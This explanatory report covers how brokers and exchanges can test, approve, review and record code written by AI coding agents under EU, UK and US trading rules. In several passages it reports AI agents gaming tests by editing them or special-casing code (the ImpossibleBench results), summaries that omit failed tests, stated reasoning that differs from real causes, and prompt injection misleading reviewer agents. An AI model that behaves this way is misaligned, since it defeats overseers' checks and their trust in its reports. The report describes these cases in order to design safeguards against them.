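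Using different agents still helped. The programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, but when Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average fell to 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure per million tests.

These experiments compared programs with programs, so they do not directly measure how often an agent's tests share the mistakes in its code. But a test writer also has to work out the right answer from the specification, and is likely to have trouble with the same passages. The launch program is also small and mostly geometric, while a router has to track events over time, so studies in the router's setting would be better evidence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*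 (2026) notes that research on AI-written code has mainly measured correctness, diversity and quality, none of which shows whether programs fail independently.

Having another company's model write the tests is better than using the model that wrote the code, but it does not replace an approved specification. Ambiguous passages in the specification are the most dangerous, because every model may misread them in the same way. If two models disagree about the expected result, the firm can ask the trading desk what it should be.

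### Passing tests without meeting the requirement

Shared misunderstandings are honest mistakes in that nothing in the agent's instructions pointed to the right answer. But an agent may also have the correct instructions and violate them to pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or adding special cases to the code. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

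The tasks were artificial, and newer models may behave differently. Some agents may also have reasonably taken the tests as the better guide to what the user wanted. But the same thing could happen at a broker. If the desk has lowered the maximum order size and nobody has updated the test, an agent trying to pass every test might restore the old limit. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating almost disappeared. A firm can do the same by keeping its final acceptance tests where the coding agent can't read or change them.

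Even tests that the agent didn't write can miss many problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' changes that had passed the projects' tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written or hard to maintain, so this is not a defect rate. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably better. But a firm that plans to release changes automatically once they pass its tests should first find out how many its own engineers would reject.

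Figures from companies are less informative. CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 200 technology leaders and found that 81% had seen more production problems linked to AI-generated code, according to Bulda and Degtiarenko. The survey doesn't show that the code was worse, because a company that releases twice as much code of the same quality should expect about twice as many problems.

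### What agents can add to testing

Firms should compare an agent's tests with the testing they actually do, which is often far from ideal. The FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that most carried out the required conformance tests, but some had poorly defined procedures for them. Some firms' simulation tests were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market scenarios. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations.

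Agents could help with much of this. Few developers will write a test for every sequence in which a fill, a cancellation and a lost connection can occur, but an agent can write them all in an afternoon. It can also build a second version of a component for comparison, or turn each past incident into a permanent test. The agent needs an oracle for these tests too, but some oracles are simple. One is that the router must never buy more shares than the customer asked for, whatever the sequence of events.

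Agents can also prepare replays of recorded market data. The FCA found that some firms chose periods of market stress for their simulations and quickly added new ones as they occurred. An agent could add a replay after every turbulent day and test each code change against the whole collection. If the data include the firm's own orders, DORA's technical standard generally requires the firm to anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise them before storing them in a test environment. It allows exceptions for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval.

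When a firm uses a replay to check that a change is minor, it treats the old version's behaviour as correct. The new midpoint order has no old behaviour to compare with, so somebody has to decide what the router should have done. Recorded prices also don't react to orders, so a replay can't show how the market would respond if the new version sent an order ten times larger than the old one did.

Running more random tests also has limits. The agents' programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, and a program with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million orders, a firm needs about three million consecutive passes on random tests that resemble real trading. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that statistical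 testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Trading software can tolerate more failures than aircraft software, but a router that handles ten million orders a day would still encounter a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day.

### Where formal proof can help

For some components, a firm can do better than testing examples by using a machine-checked proof that the program always has a certain property. The firm states the property in a formal language, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Such proofs used to take specialists so long that few commercial firms attempted them. Coding agents can now write many of them, and the agent's reliability matters little because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

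A pre-trade control, which blocks orders that breach the firm's limits, is a good candidate. If the limit on the value of an order is *L*, the property might be that for every order the program sends,

price × quantity ≤ *L*

A proof can show that a property of the code holds for every possible order, not just the million that a test might check. The statement of that property is also short enough for a risk manager to read and approve, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines.

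But someone still has to check that the statement means the right thing. London share prices are usually quoted in pence. Suppose an agent divides every price by 100 to convert it into pounds, but one data feed already supplies pounds. The control will then value orders priced from that feed at a hundredth of the true figure and let through orders far above the limit. A proof about the calculated value would still be valid, because formal proof checks the code against the specification and doesn't catch errors in the specification itself.

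| Component | What a firm could prove | What it would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | No order above the limit leaves the program | Whether incoming prices are in the expected units |
| Order tracking | Filled and open quantities never add up to more than the customer's order | Whether the exchange's messages mean what the program assumes |
| Kill switch | Once activated, the program sends only cancellations | Whether the cancellations reach the exchange in time |
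| Matching engine | Better-priced orders trade first, and earlier ones first at the same price | Speed under heavy load |
| Trading strategy | Orders stay within fixed limits on price and size | Behaviour in a stressed market |

Proof suits components with clear rules and few dependencies on the outside world. A trading strategy's behaviour in a stressed market depends on how other traders react, and nobody has a complete specification of their behaviour. An agent might write an algorithm that sells shares at 9% of the market's trading volume, and prove that it never exceeds that rate. In a panic, other firms may pass the same shares back and forth. This raises the volume, so the algorithm sells faster into a falling market while still obeying its rule. A simulation with artificial traders that respond to each other might reveal this, but its results depend on how the firm or its agent assumes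 those traders will behave.

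## Approval and human review

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from tests, replays and proofs is good enough for a change to go live. EU and UK law requires a person to make this decision, at least for the most important changes to trading algorithms. The US rules for exchanges are more flexible on this point. Approvers used to review roughly as much code as a team of programmers could write. With agents on the team, there may be several times as much code to review in the same amount of time.

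### What the approval rules require

Article 5(2) of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to have a designated person authorise a deployment or substantial update. Article 11 separately requires a designated person to review each material change to production before it is made. Neither article stops a firm from giving both jobs to the same person.

Article 5(6) limits the authorisation duty to algorithms "leading to order execution". An algorithm that picks shares to buy but leaves a trader to place the orders by hand would probably fall outside it. Article 11 has no such limit, so if that algorithm runs in a production environment related to algorithmic trading, a designated person must still review any material change to it, even if nobody has to authorise the update under Article 5(2).

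DORA's technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), covers all changes to software and systems, however small. Article 17 requires independence between the "functions" that approve changes and those that request and implement them, rather than between individual people. According to the recitals, the aim is to prevent conflicts of interest and make sure that firms evaluate changes objectively. DORA doesn't apply in the UK. A UK firm working only under the UK version of RTS 6 must name an approver, but Articles 5 and 11, at least, don't expressly require it to keep that approver separate from the author.

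Regulation SCI in the eCFR requires only that US exchanges have "a system of internal controls over changes" and doesn't mention an approver. The policies must be reasonably designed, but the provision that lets an exchange rely on recognised standards for its capacity and security policies does not cover change controls. An exchange that automated its approvals would therefore have to show that the design itself was reasonable.

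### What an agent may do under each rule

None of these provisions restricts who, or what, may write the code. The table's last column is inference.

| Provision | What it requires | Could an agent give the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, Article 5(2) | A designated person authorises deployment or a substantial update | No |
| RTS 6, Article 11 | A designated person reviews each material production change first | No |
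| DORA standard, Article 17 | Approving functions are independent of requesting and implementing functions | Not expressly excluded, if the functions are really independent |
| Regulation SCI, Rule 1001(b) | Testing and internal controls over changes | Not expressly excluded, if the controls are reasonably designed |

Under RTS 6, an AI agent cannot be the designated approver because the approver must be a "person", which in legal usage means a human being or a company. A firm might therefore argue that it could designate an outside company. An agent can still prepare the approver's file, recommend whether to approve the change, or block a change it finds faulty, because a firm may add checks beyond the legal minimum.

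A firm might try to automate approval by having a person authorise a whole class of changes in advance. The wording of Article 11 makes this difficult for material changes, because it requires a prior review "of that change", and nobody can review a change that an agent hasn't written yet. If a change isn't material, RTS 6 allows the firm to approve it based on a fixed set of tests alone, though in the EU, DORA's separation of functions would still apply.

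An exchange could argue that an automated gate is itself an internal control under Regulation SCI, and the wording seems to support that. But the same rule also requires a plan for assessing how systems work, and responsible staff and people who know the relevant law must take part in those assessments. An exchange that automated approval would therefore still need people who understand its systems well enough to find a compliance problem.

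### When the approver also gave the instructions

When an agent writes a change, the developer who gave it the task often reviews the result. Under DORA, this review may not count as an independent check, even though the developer did not write the code. She requested the change, the agent implemented it on her behalf, and she then approved it, so the approving function is not independent of the requesting one. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because Article 17 names requesting as well as implementing.

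The person who instructed the agent is a weaker reviewer of its code than a colleague would be. If she forgot to tell the agent about trading halts, she may well forget to look for them in the code, and she also wants the task finished. A firm can fix this by sending the change to someone who didn't instruct the agent, but involving a second person in each change uses up some of the time the agent saved.

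Permissions can enforce the separation between proposing and approving changes. The DORA standard requires firms to segregate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that could be used to get round controls. An agent that works through a developer's account has all of her permissions. If she can approve other people's changes, the agent technically can too, and the log will show her name. The standard also calls for firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to make sure that actions can be traced to the users who performed them. Giving the agent its own account, which can propose changes but not approve them, addresses both problems.

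### What an approver has to understand

None of the four provisions specifies what the approver should know, so a firm could in theory designate someone who cannot read code. That could be reasonable, because a head of trading may be better able than a programmer to judge whether the router should chase a moving price. But approval is only a useful check if the approver could have had a reason to refuse.

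For the midpoint order, the approver should be able to explain how the router's orders will differ tomorrow, which mistake would cost the most, what evidence makes that mistake unlikely, and how to undo the change. She doesn't need to have read every line, but she should know whether anyone has. A simple check is to ask her, before she sees the test result, what the router will do if the exchange rejects a replacement order. If she can't predict it, she is relying on the agent's summary to approve the change.

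Article 11 makes the depth of a review proportionate to the "magnitude" of the change but doesn't define the word. It is more naturally read as the change's possible effect than as the number of lines changed, which is a poor guide here, as it is for classification.

Article 5(3) of RTS 6 also requires a firm's development methods to set out sufficient resources and "procedures to seek instructions" within the firm. This requirement matters more with agents than it did before. A human programmer can seek instructions by asking a colleague in person, but an agent needs a written rule for when to stop and whom to ask. The rule might require it to stop whenever the request doesn't settle what happens to a customer's order. If the agent raises such questions before writing the code, the approver doesn't have to discover them afterwards. A firm that doubles its agents without adding reviewers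 may also have trouble showing that it has allocated sufficient resources.

### How much code people can review

The time a review takes is the number of changed lines divided by the reading rate. Suppose a firm's agents change 20,000 lines a week and a careful reviewer covers 300 lines an hour. Then

20,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 67 reviewer-hours a week

The rate of 300 lines an hour is an assumption. A real rate would depend on the code, who reviews it and what they are looking for. The next table shows how much the results change with the rate. It is based on 15 hours of review a week per reviewer, since reviewers also have other work.

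| Lines an hour | Time per line | Hours for 20,000 lines | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24 seconds | 133 | 9 |
| 300 | 12 seconds | 67 | 5 |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 33 | 3 |

The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how long reviewers spend on each line. If the firm has two reviewers with 15 hours each and still approves all 20,000 lines, they spend an average of 5.4 seconds per line. A supervisor or the firm's management could work this out from the firm's records without reading any code.

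Line count is a crude measure of review work. Perhaps half of the 20,000 lines are tests, which many reviewers skim. But in the earlier example of the simulated exchange, the agent's false assumption was in the test code, which suggests that reviewers who skim tests can miss serious errors. Agents also differ from people in how much code they write for the same task, and a firm that gets its agents to make shorter changes saves review time without losing anything it wanted.

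Each change may also take longer to review when an agent wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. If review time rises in proportion, the 67 hours become about 75. The study only compared existing reviews, so the extra rounds could mean that the code was worse, that reviewers were more careful with it, or that people gave agents different kinds of task.

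### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Even reviewers who have enough time can review poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces with less checking than it deserves. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how this could happen when agents write the description of a change and link it to the problem it is meant to solve. The text looks authoritative, so the person responsible approves it without checking. If the link is wrong, later stages start from the wrong context, and the system may even choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The argument is plausible, but it describes a risk in a proposed system, and the paper does not report how often people make this mistake.

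The experiments address related questions. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. In the first trial, which ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024, one group saw the AI's fixes and the other did not. Reviews took longer when more suggestions were shown, because reviewers felt they had to check the fixes as well as the original code. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who could still open them.

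This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, since these reviewers did not approve the AI's work without checking it. It also shows that checking takes time. But the trial did not measure how many faults the reviewers caught, only how long their reviews took.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they neither saved time nor became more confident. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. This matters for a broker because a reviewer who is busy with badly named variables may have less attention left for a bug that sends the same order twice.

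There is still little direct evidence on how well people review agent-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-written contributions to software projects, lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects that controlled studies still need to investigate. None of this evidence comes from a trading firm, where the money at stake may make reviewers more careful or the pressure to release may make them less careful.

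A firm can test its reviewers by planting known faults in some of the changes it sends for review and counting how many they catch, while the release system blocks the planted versions from production. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Repeating the test each quarter would narrow that range and show whether the rate is falling.

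Reviewers might catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve, because they see faults less often. Suppose agents make 100 changes a week, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, so 0.8 faulty changes a week get through. A year later, agents make 400 changes a week, only 0.5% are faulty, and reviewers catch 30% of the faults. The firm now releases 1.4 faulty changes a week, even though each change is less likely to be faulty.

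### The debate over the human in the loop

This kind of control is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. During 2026, firms and officials in the UK have expressed doubts about it.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), published in February, covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants saw agentic AI as a challenge to the whole concept of keeping a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The Bank also convenes a consortium of AI experts from firms and elsewhere. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office to market-facing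 work. One member thought errors might become hard to detect from outputs alone, so firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time. According to the minutes of the June meeting, members observed that firms widely rely on having a human in the loop, but that it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm rehearses how its systems would respond to unexpected inputs.

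These views come from people whose firms would save money if human review became less demanding, and the minutes state that the views don't indicate future policy. But officials have made a similar point. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They thought it more important for firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process.

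The FSB's draft guidance in June took the same approach. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported the FSB's concern that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, and could make errors along the way, before staff can intervene. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft favoured what it called human-in-command for agents. Under this model, people set limits on what an agent may do but don't approve each decision, because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale.

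Other regulators, by contrast, were emphasizing human oversight. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported in May that the European Banking Authority was meeting national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks. The FSB's final version, published in October, was stricter than its draft. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that they do not reason like people.

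Much of this debate is about agents that act while a business is running, for example by handling payments. Human approval is more practical for software changes. An agent that reacts to a market in milliseconds can't wait for a person, but a new version of an order router can usually wait a few hours. One approval also covers every order the new version will ever send, perhaps millions, so an hour of review amounts to very little time per order. The argument about speed is therefore weak here, except for urgent fixes, but the argument about volume still applies in full.

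None of these statements changes Article 5(2) or Article 11 of RTS 6. An EU or UK firm would be breaking a binding rule if it stopped having a person review material changes because officials had doubted the value of human review. A firm can instead respond to those doubts by making someone responsible for whether its reviews catch faults.

### Ways to match review to output

The simplest remedy is to let agents produce only as much code as people can review. With 30 reviewer-hours a week at 300 lines an hour, the firm accepts at most 9,000 changed lines, and the agents wait when the queue is full. People read every change before it reaches production, and the firm can still use its agents for other work, such as writing more tests for existing code. But the firm gives up more than half of the 20,000 lines it could have had. Some of those lines would have fixed faults, so a tight limit also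 carries a safety risk. Managers are also tempted to raise the assumed reading rate instead of hiring reviewers.

Tiering by risk uses the same hours more sensibly. The FSB's June draft recommends streamlined processes for low-risk uses of AI and rigorous ones for high-risk uses, and proportionate depth is already the rule in Article 11. Applied to the 20,000 lines, it might look like this:

| Type of code | Lines a week | How much people read | Lines an hour | Hours |
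|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order logic, limits, kill switch, venue access | 2,000 | All | 150 | 13 |
| Other code that could affect orders | 6,000 | All | 300 | 20 |
| Reporting screens and internal tools | 12,000 | A random 10% | 300 | 4 |

The total is about 37 hours instead of 67, and the dangerous code gets twice as much time per line. The saving comes entirely from the 10,800 lines in the last row that nobody reads, so the scheme depends on sorting the code correctly. In the EU, those lines still need independent approval. A firm could argue that a release system with fixed tests provides this approval, as long as a separate team owns the tests and the agents can't alter them. No supervisor appears to have confirmed this reading.

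Reviewing a random sample of changes is a good way to measure quality but a poor way to stop a particular fault. If three of 100 changes are faulty and people review ten at random, there is a 73% chance they see none of the three. Under RTS 6, sampling cannot replace review of material changes, because Article 11 covers "any" such change. For minor changes, sampling can show over several months that the fault rate is rising.

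Alternatively, the approver could review the specification and the test evidence instead of the code. She might read two pages on what the router should do, the expected results that the trading desk worked out, and a list of every order whose outcome changed in a replay. This takes perhaps an hour, whether the change is 200 lines or 5,000. It also suits the approvers senior management is likely to designate, who often know trading better than programming. Article 11 requires a review of the change but does not explicitly require the reviewer to read the code, so this is probably allowed.

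This approach misses behaviour that nobody thought to specify. An agent might leave in a debugging option that turns off the price check when an order carries a certain label. The label isn't in the specification, so no test uses it and the replay shows no difference, but someone reading the code could spot the option in seconds. Order logic and risk controls should therefore get a code review as well as this evidence. For other code, an hour may be better spent on the evidence than on reading the code.

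The remaining candidate is a second AI, which can read all 20,000 lines without getting tired and costs little. Evidence on the usefulness of its comments is mixed. In the study by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Adopted suggestions from AI were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked what the code was for and passed on knowledge. Adoption is an imperfect measure, since developers may ignore good advice, and newer models are probably better reviewers than those in the study.

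The larger danger is that a human reviewer may read less carefully because a second AI has already checked the code. Suppose a person working alone catches 60% of faults, and an AI reviewer catches half of whatever the person misses. Together they catch 80%. If the person's own rate drops to 40%, they catch 70%. If it drops to 20%, they catch 60%, which is no more than the person originally caught alone.

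The firm can limit this by how it arranges the work. The AI reviewer should be able to block a change but not approve one, so that its mistakes mostly cause delays. People should record their own view before they see the AI's comments, which also fits the finding that reviewers worked faster with the AI's fixes collapsed. Of all these remedies, tiering makes the best use of the available hours, and the others work best within it. Top-tier changes get a full reading plus test evidence, while bottom-tier changes get AI review with sampling. If the top tier alone exceeds the reviewers' hours in any week, the fallback is to cap output.

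### Whether two agents can separate duties

A firm might claim that it has separated duties if one agent writes a change and a second agent, running on the same model, approves it. This arrangement can't satisfy RTS 6 for material changes to EU and UK trading systems, because a person must be involved. The claim could matter for minor changes in the EU and for US exchanges.

The case for letting one agent approve another's changes begins with the wording of the DORA standard, which separates functions. Two agents can have separate accounts, instructions and permissions, so that the agent that writes a change can't release it and the agent that approves it can't edit it. The standard's rules on identity already cover "systems" as well as natural persons. Its recitals give conflicts of interest as a reason for the separation, and an agent has no bonus tied to a release date and no friendships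 with colleagues. Firms also routinely accept reviews between human colleagues who trained together and sit side by side, and who aren't fully independent either.

However, according to the recitals, approval should also be objective and effective. The experiments on shared faults suggest that a reviewer that misreads the specification in the same way as the author is not effective. The two agents can also fail together for reasons other than a shared misreading. An attacker could hide an instruction in a file that both agents read, and text that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the other. When the supplier updates the model, the author and the reviewer also change on the same day.

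The most serious objection to letting one agent approve another's changes is that the same person may control both. Separation of duties exists so that no one can push a change through alone. If one engineer writes the instructions for both agents, she can tell the second to approve whatever the first produces, and the log will show two accounts even though one person made the decision. Using a different company's model for the approver would reduce shared mistakes but would not solve this problem.

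On balance, two agents on one model can satisfy the narrow rule about access rights if the firm sets up their accounts properly, but they are weak evidence of an independent approving function. In its June draft on AI governance in general, the FSB similarly considers it essential that testing and evaluation stay functionally separate from development teams, and that those who do this work have the skill and authority to challenge the developers. The firm's claim to independent approval would be much stronger if the approving agent ran on a different model and belonged to a team that the developers could not instruct.

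A firm can test its arrangement by asking one engineer to try to get a harmless, unapproved change into a copy of production, using only her normal access and the agents available to her. If she succeeds without help from another person, using two agents has not given the firm separation of duties.

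## Change records and the people named in them

Separating duties is of little use after an error if the firm can't show who did what. When a router sends the same order twice, somebody has to trace the order to a version of the code, to the change that produced that version, and to a person who can explain the change. The opening chapter of RTS 6, *General organisational requirements*, already requires firms to have "clear lines of accountability" for developing and updating their algorithms. When an agent writes the change, it is difficult to decide which person to name as accountable.

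### Who made the change

Under Article 5(7) of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm's record of each material change to its algorithmic trading software must show the date, "the person that has made the change", the approver and the nature of the change. The UK version has the same wording. The duty to keep these records is broader than the duty to authorise updates, because it also covers software that doesn't lead to order execution. For example, a material change to a program that cleans market data for the trading algorithms needs a record, even though the program never sends an order.

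An agent is not legally a person, so its name can't satisfy the second requirement. The most natural person to name is the developer who instructed it. Nobody thinks of a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, as the maker of a change, and an agent could count as a more capable tool of the same kind. Naming the developer works well if they asked for the midpoint order and followed the work. It works less well if a scheduled job starts an agent every night to update libraries, because nobody asked for the specific change. The closest equivalent is then whoever set up the job and wrote its standing instructions.

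Article 5(7) lists the maker and the approver of a change separately. A firm could name the approver as the maker too, since the change would not have reached production without her, but the record would lose information. In the EU, using one name for both would also suggest that the firm had not met DORA's requirement to separate the functions that approve and implement changes.

The easiest name to find in the logs is that of the agent's account owner. That could be an engineer who set up forty agents and has never seen the change. He could help investigate access rights, but he couldn't tell a supervisor why the router resends a rejected order.

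The firm could also record that nobody made the change. This may be the most accurate record, but a blank field doesn't let the firm identify a person. Or the firm could enter its own name, because a company is a legal person. That might satisfy the rule's wording, but every record would then contain the same name.

The developer who gave the instruction is the best person to name as the maker of the change, because she is most likely to know what it was for. No supervisor appears to have confirmed this choice. Article 5(7) doesn't prescribe a form with a single field for the maker, so a firm can record the developer, the agent and the account separately and label each one.

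### What US exchanges and brokers have to keep

Regulation SCI requires more records but doesn't specify an author. Under Rule 1005 in the eCFR, large alternative trading systems and some other covered entities must keep all documents relating to their compliance, including records of "any changes" to their systems. They must keep these documents for at least five years, and keep them readily accessible to the SEC for the first two. A separate SEC rule requires exchanges and clearing agencies to keep all their compliance documents too. Since "any changes" includes minor ones, an alternative trading system can't reduce its record-keeping by classing most of its agents' work as immaterial.

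Regulation SCI requires each covered entity to designate and document "responsible SCI personnel" for each system, rather than for each change. These are the senior managers responsible for the system and anyone they delegate to. This suits agents better than the EU wording does, because a system has an owner whether a person or an agent wrote its latest version. But it is less helpful for finding someone who understands a particular change, because a senior manager may own a system that agents change 200 times a week.

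If an outside service keeps required records for an exchange, Rule 1007 requires the exchange to obtain a signed undertaking that the SEC may examine them. The rule was written for ordinary record-keeping services, but an exchange that relied on an agent's logs to show that it had tested a change would struggle to argue that those logs are not required records. The simplest solution is for the exchange to keep its own copy of the logs.

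The most specific advice for brokers is in FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025). It suggests that firms monitoring generative AI might store logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", and track which version of a model they used and when. It also lists auditability among the risks of AI agents, because the result of a long chain of steps can be hard to trace or explain. FINRA presents these as points to consider and states that the report creates no new requirements. The advice covers generative AI in general, but FINRA lists writing code as one of its uses.

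### A record for one agent-written change

The table shows what a firm might keep for the midpoint order. Article 5(7) requires the first four rows, and the others are additions an investigator would probably want.

| Field | Example | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finished 2 December, 14:10; released 4 December, 07:05 | Which orders the new version could have affected |
| Person who made it | Developer A, who instructed the agent through agent account 17 | Who can explain the purpose |
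| Person who approved it | Head of electronic trading | Who accepted the risk |
| Nature | Material; adds midpoint orders at one exchange | Whether the firm applied the right checks |
| Instruction | Full text, plus version 3 of the specification | Whether anyone told the agent about rejected replacements |
| Model and version | Exact model identifier, agent software version and settings | Which other changes came from the same model |
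| Tools used | File editor, test runner, exchange's test system | Whether the agent could have altered anything else |
| Files read | 46 files, including the exchange's March manual | Whether the agent used outdated information |
| Tests run | 212 runs; all 1,140 tests passed in the last one; agent edited two existing tests | Whether the agent weakened a test to pass it |
| Human edits | 11 lines by Developer A on rejected replacements | Which lines a person wrote |
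| Approver's evidence | Specification, replay results, all changes to order logic | What the approver knew when she agreed |

Suppose the router sends some orders twice because the exchange changed its treatment of rejected replacements in June. An investigator using the four required fields would find Developer A, who might not know what went wrong. The list of files shows that the agent read the March manual. The firm can then search its records for every other change based on that manual and check them. It could rarely do this for human programmers, because firms don't usually log which parts of a manual a programmer reads.

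RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. If the firm also records which version of the algorithm was running at the time, it can trace a bad order to the instruction behind it in a few minutes.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If agents make 200 changes a week and the full log of each takes up 5 megabytes, the firm accumulates 260 gigabytes in five years, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The bigger problem is that logs can contain passwords, customer orders and details of trading strategies. A firm that keeps full logs needs to remove passwords before storing them and restrict who can read them.

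The log should come from the software that runs the agent, which can record each command and result automatically. The agent's own summary is convenient for the approver, but it can omit a failed test or misdescribe an edit. The agent also shouldn't have permission to alter the log, for the same reason that a trader shouldn't be able to edit the record of her own trades.

### Signed commits and build provenance

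Even a detailed record is weak evidence if someone could have altered it later. Version control software provides some protection by giving each commit a hash, which is a short fingerprint that it calculates from the contents. In simplified form, the hash of the *n*th commit is

hashₙ = H(contentsₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

where H is a function whose result changes completely if even one character of the input does. Because each hash depends on the one before, altering an old commit changes the hashes of all the later ones. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the whole history, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that its developers and agents can't alter.

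A signed commit includes a digital signature, which a developer makes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly these contents. This doesn't prove that the key's owner wrote or even read the code. In Git, the most widely used version control software, the author's name is plain text that anyone can set to anything. If an agent on a developer's computer can use her key, its signature is indistinguishable from hers.

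Agents should have their own signing keys, and the firm should require a person's signature for approval. The person's key can sit on a small device that signs only when someone touches it, which an agent can't do. The touch shows that somebody was present and agreed, though not that the approval was meaningful.

Signed commits cover the source code, but the production servers run a program that another system builds from it. Build provenance is a signed statement from the build system that records which commit it used, which instructions it followed and the hash of the program it produced. If that hash matches the hash of the program on the server, the firm has good evidence that the server is running the code the approver saw.

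Build provenance is only as reliable as the build system, because an agent that controlled that system could add code to the program and still produce a valid provenance statement. Neither kind of signature shows that the code is correct, and a fully documented order router can still send every order twice.

### Why a full log may not explain the change

A complete log shows what an agent read, wrote and ran, but it may not show why the agent made a particular choice. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is also model output, and it may leave out things that affected the code. An agent might write that it resends a rejected order to protect the customer's place in the market, when the real influence was a pattern common in the public code it was trained on. A reviewer can't tell from the log alone whether the stated reason was the real one. Some suppliers also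 show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

The firm can't reliably find out by running the same prompt again, because models usually choose each word partly at random and the second run may differ from the first. Even with the randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences between computers can change which word the model chooses. The files may also have changed since the first run, and the supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model.

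Small differences also add up over a long task. If each step has a probability *p* of coming out the same, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps do is

*pⁿ*

If an agent takes 150 steps and a rerun has a 99% chance of repeating each one, the chance that it repeats all of them is about 22%. Two different runs can still end in the same code, but the firm can't count on it. To know exactly what the agent did, the firm has to rely on the saved log and code.

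Rerunning the prompt is still useful as an experiment. The firm can restore the original files and run the task 50 times with the same model. If the router resends rejected orders in 45 of the runs, the cause is probably in the instruction, the files or the model itself. If it never resends them, the fault probably occurs in fewer than about 6% of runs, and rewriting the instruction may not help much. The firm can then replace the March manual with the June one and run the task 50 more times. If the fault disappears, that is better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation. To run these tests, the firm needs a snapshot of the files as well as the prompt, and continued access to the same model version.

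### Who has to register when agents write the algorithm

Being named in a change record can also have legal consequences. In the US, FINRA requires brokers to register the people mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise or direct this work day to day. They have to pass the same exam as other securities traders and continue their training afterwards. FINRA announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21, after the SEC (2016) approved it.

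According to the SEC's order, a significant modification is generally any change to the code that affects the logic and functioning of the strategy. Switching to another data vendor generally doesn't count, but changing an index that the strategy uses as a benchmark does. ESMA lists new data feeds among the changes after which firms should consider retesting, so an agent's switch to another vendor could require new tests in Europe without affecting who must register in the US. The registration requirement also doesn't cover a program that only passes complete orders on to a market. The router with midpoint orders does more than that, so it is probably covered.

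The order includes several examples of who has to register. None involves AI, so the last three rows of this table are inference.

| Arrangement | Who probably has to register |
|---|---|
| A head trader designs the strategy and a lead developer supervises the programmers | The head trader and the lead developer, but not the junior programmers |
| One person designs the strategy, writes the code and directs later changes | That person |
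| An outside company builds an algorithm to order | The employee who directs the company |
| One strategist designs the algorithm and directs several agents that write it | The strategist |
| A strategist designs it, and an engineer instructs and supervises the agents | Both |
| An agent changes the strategy's logic while fixing a failed test | Whoever supervises the agent day to day |

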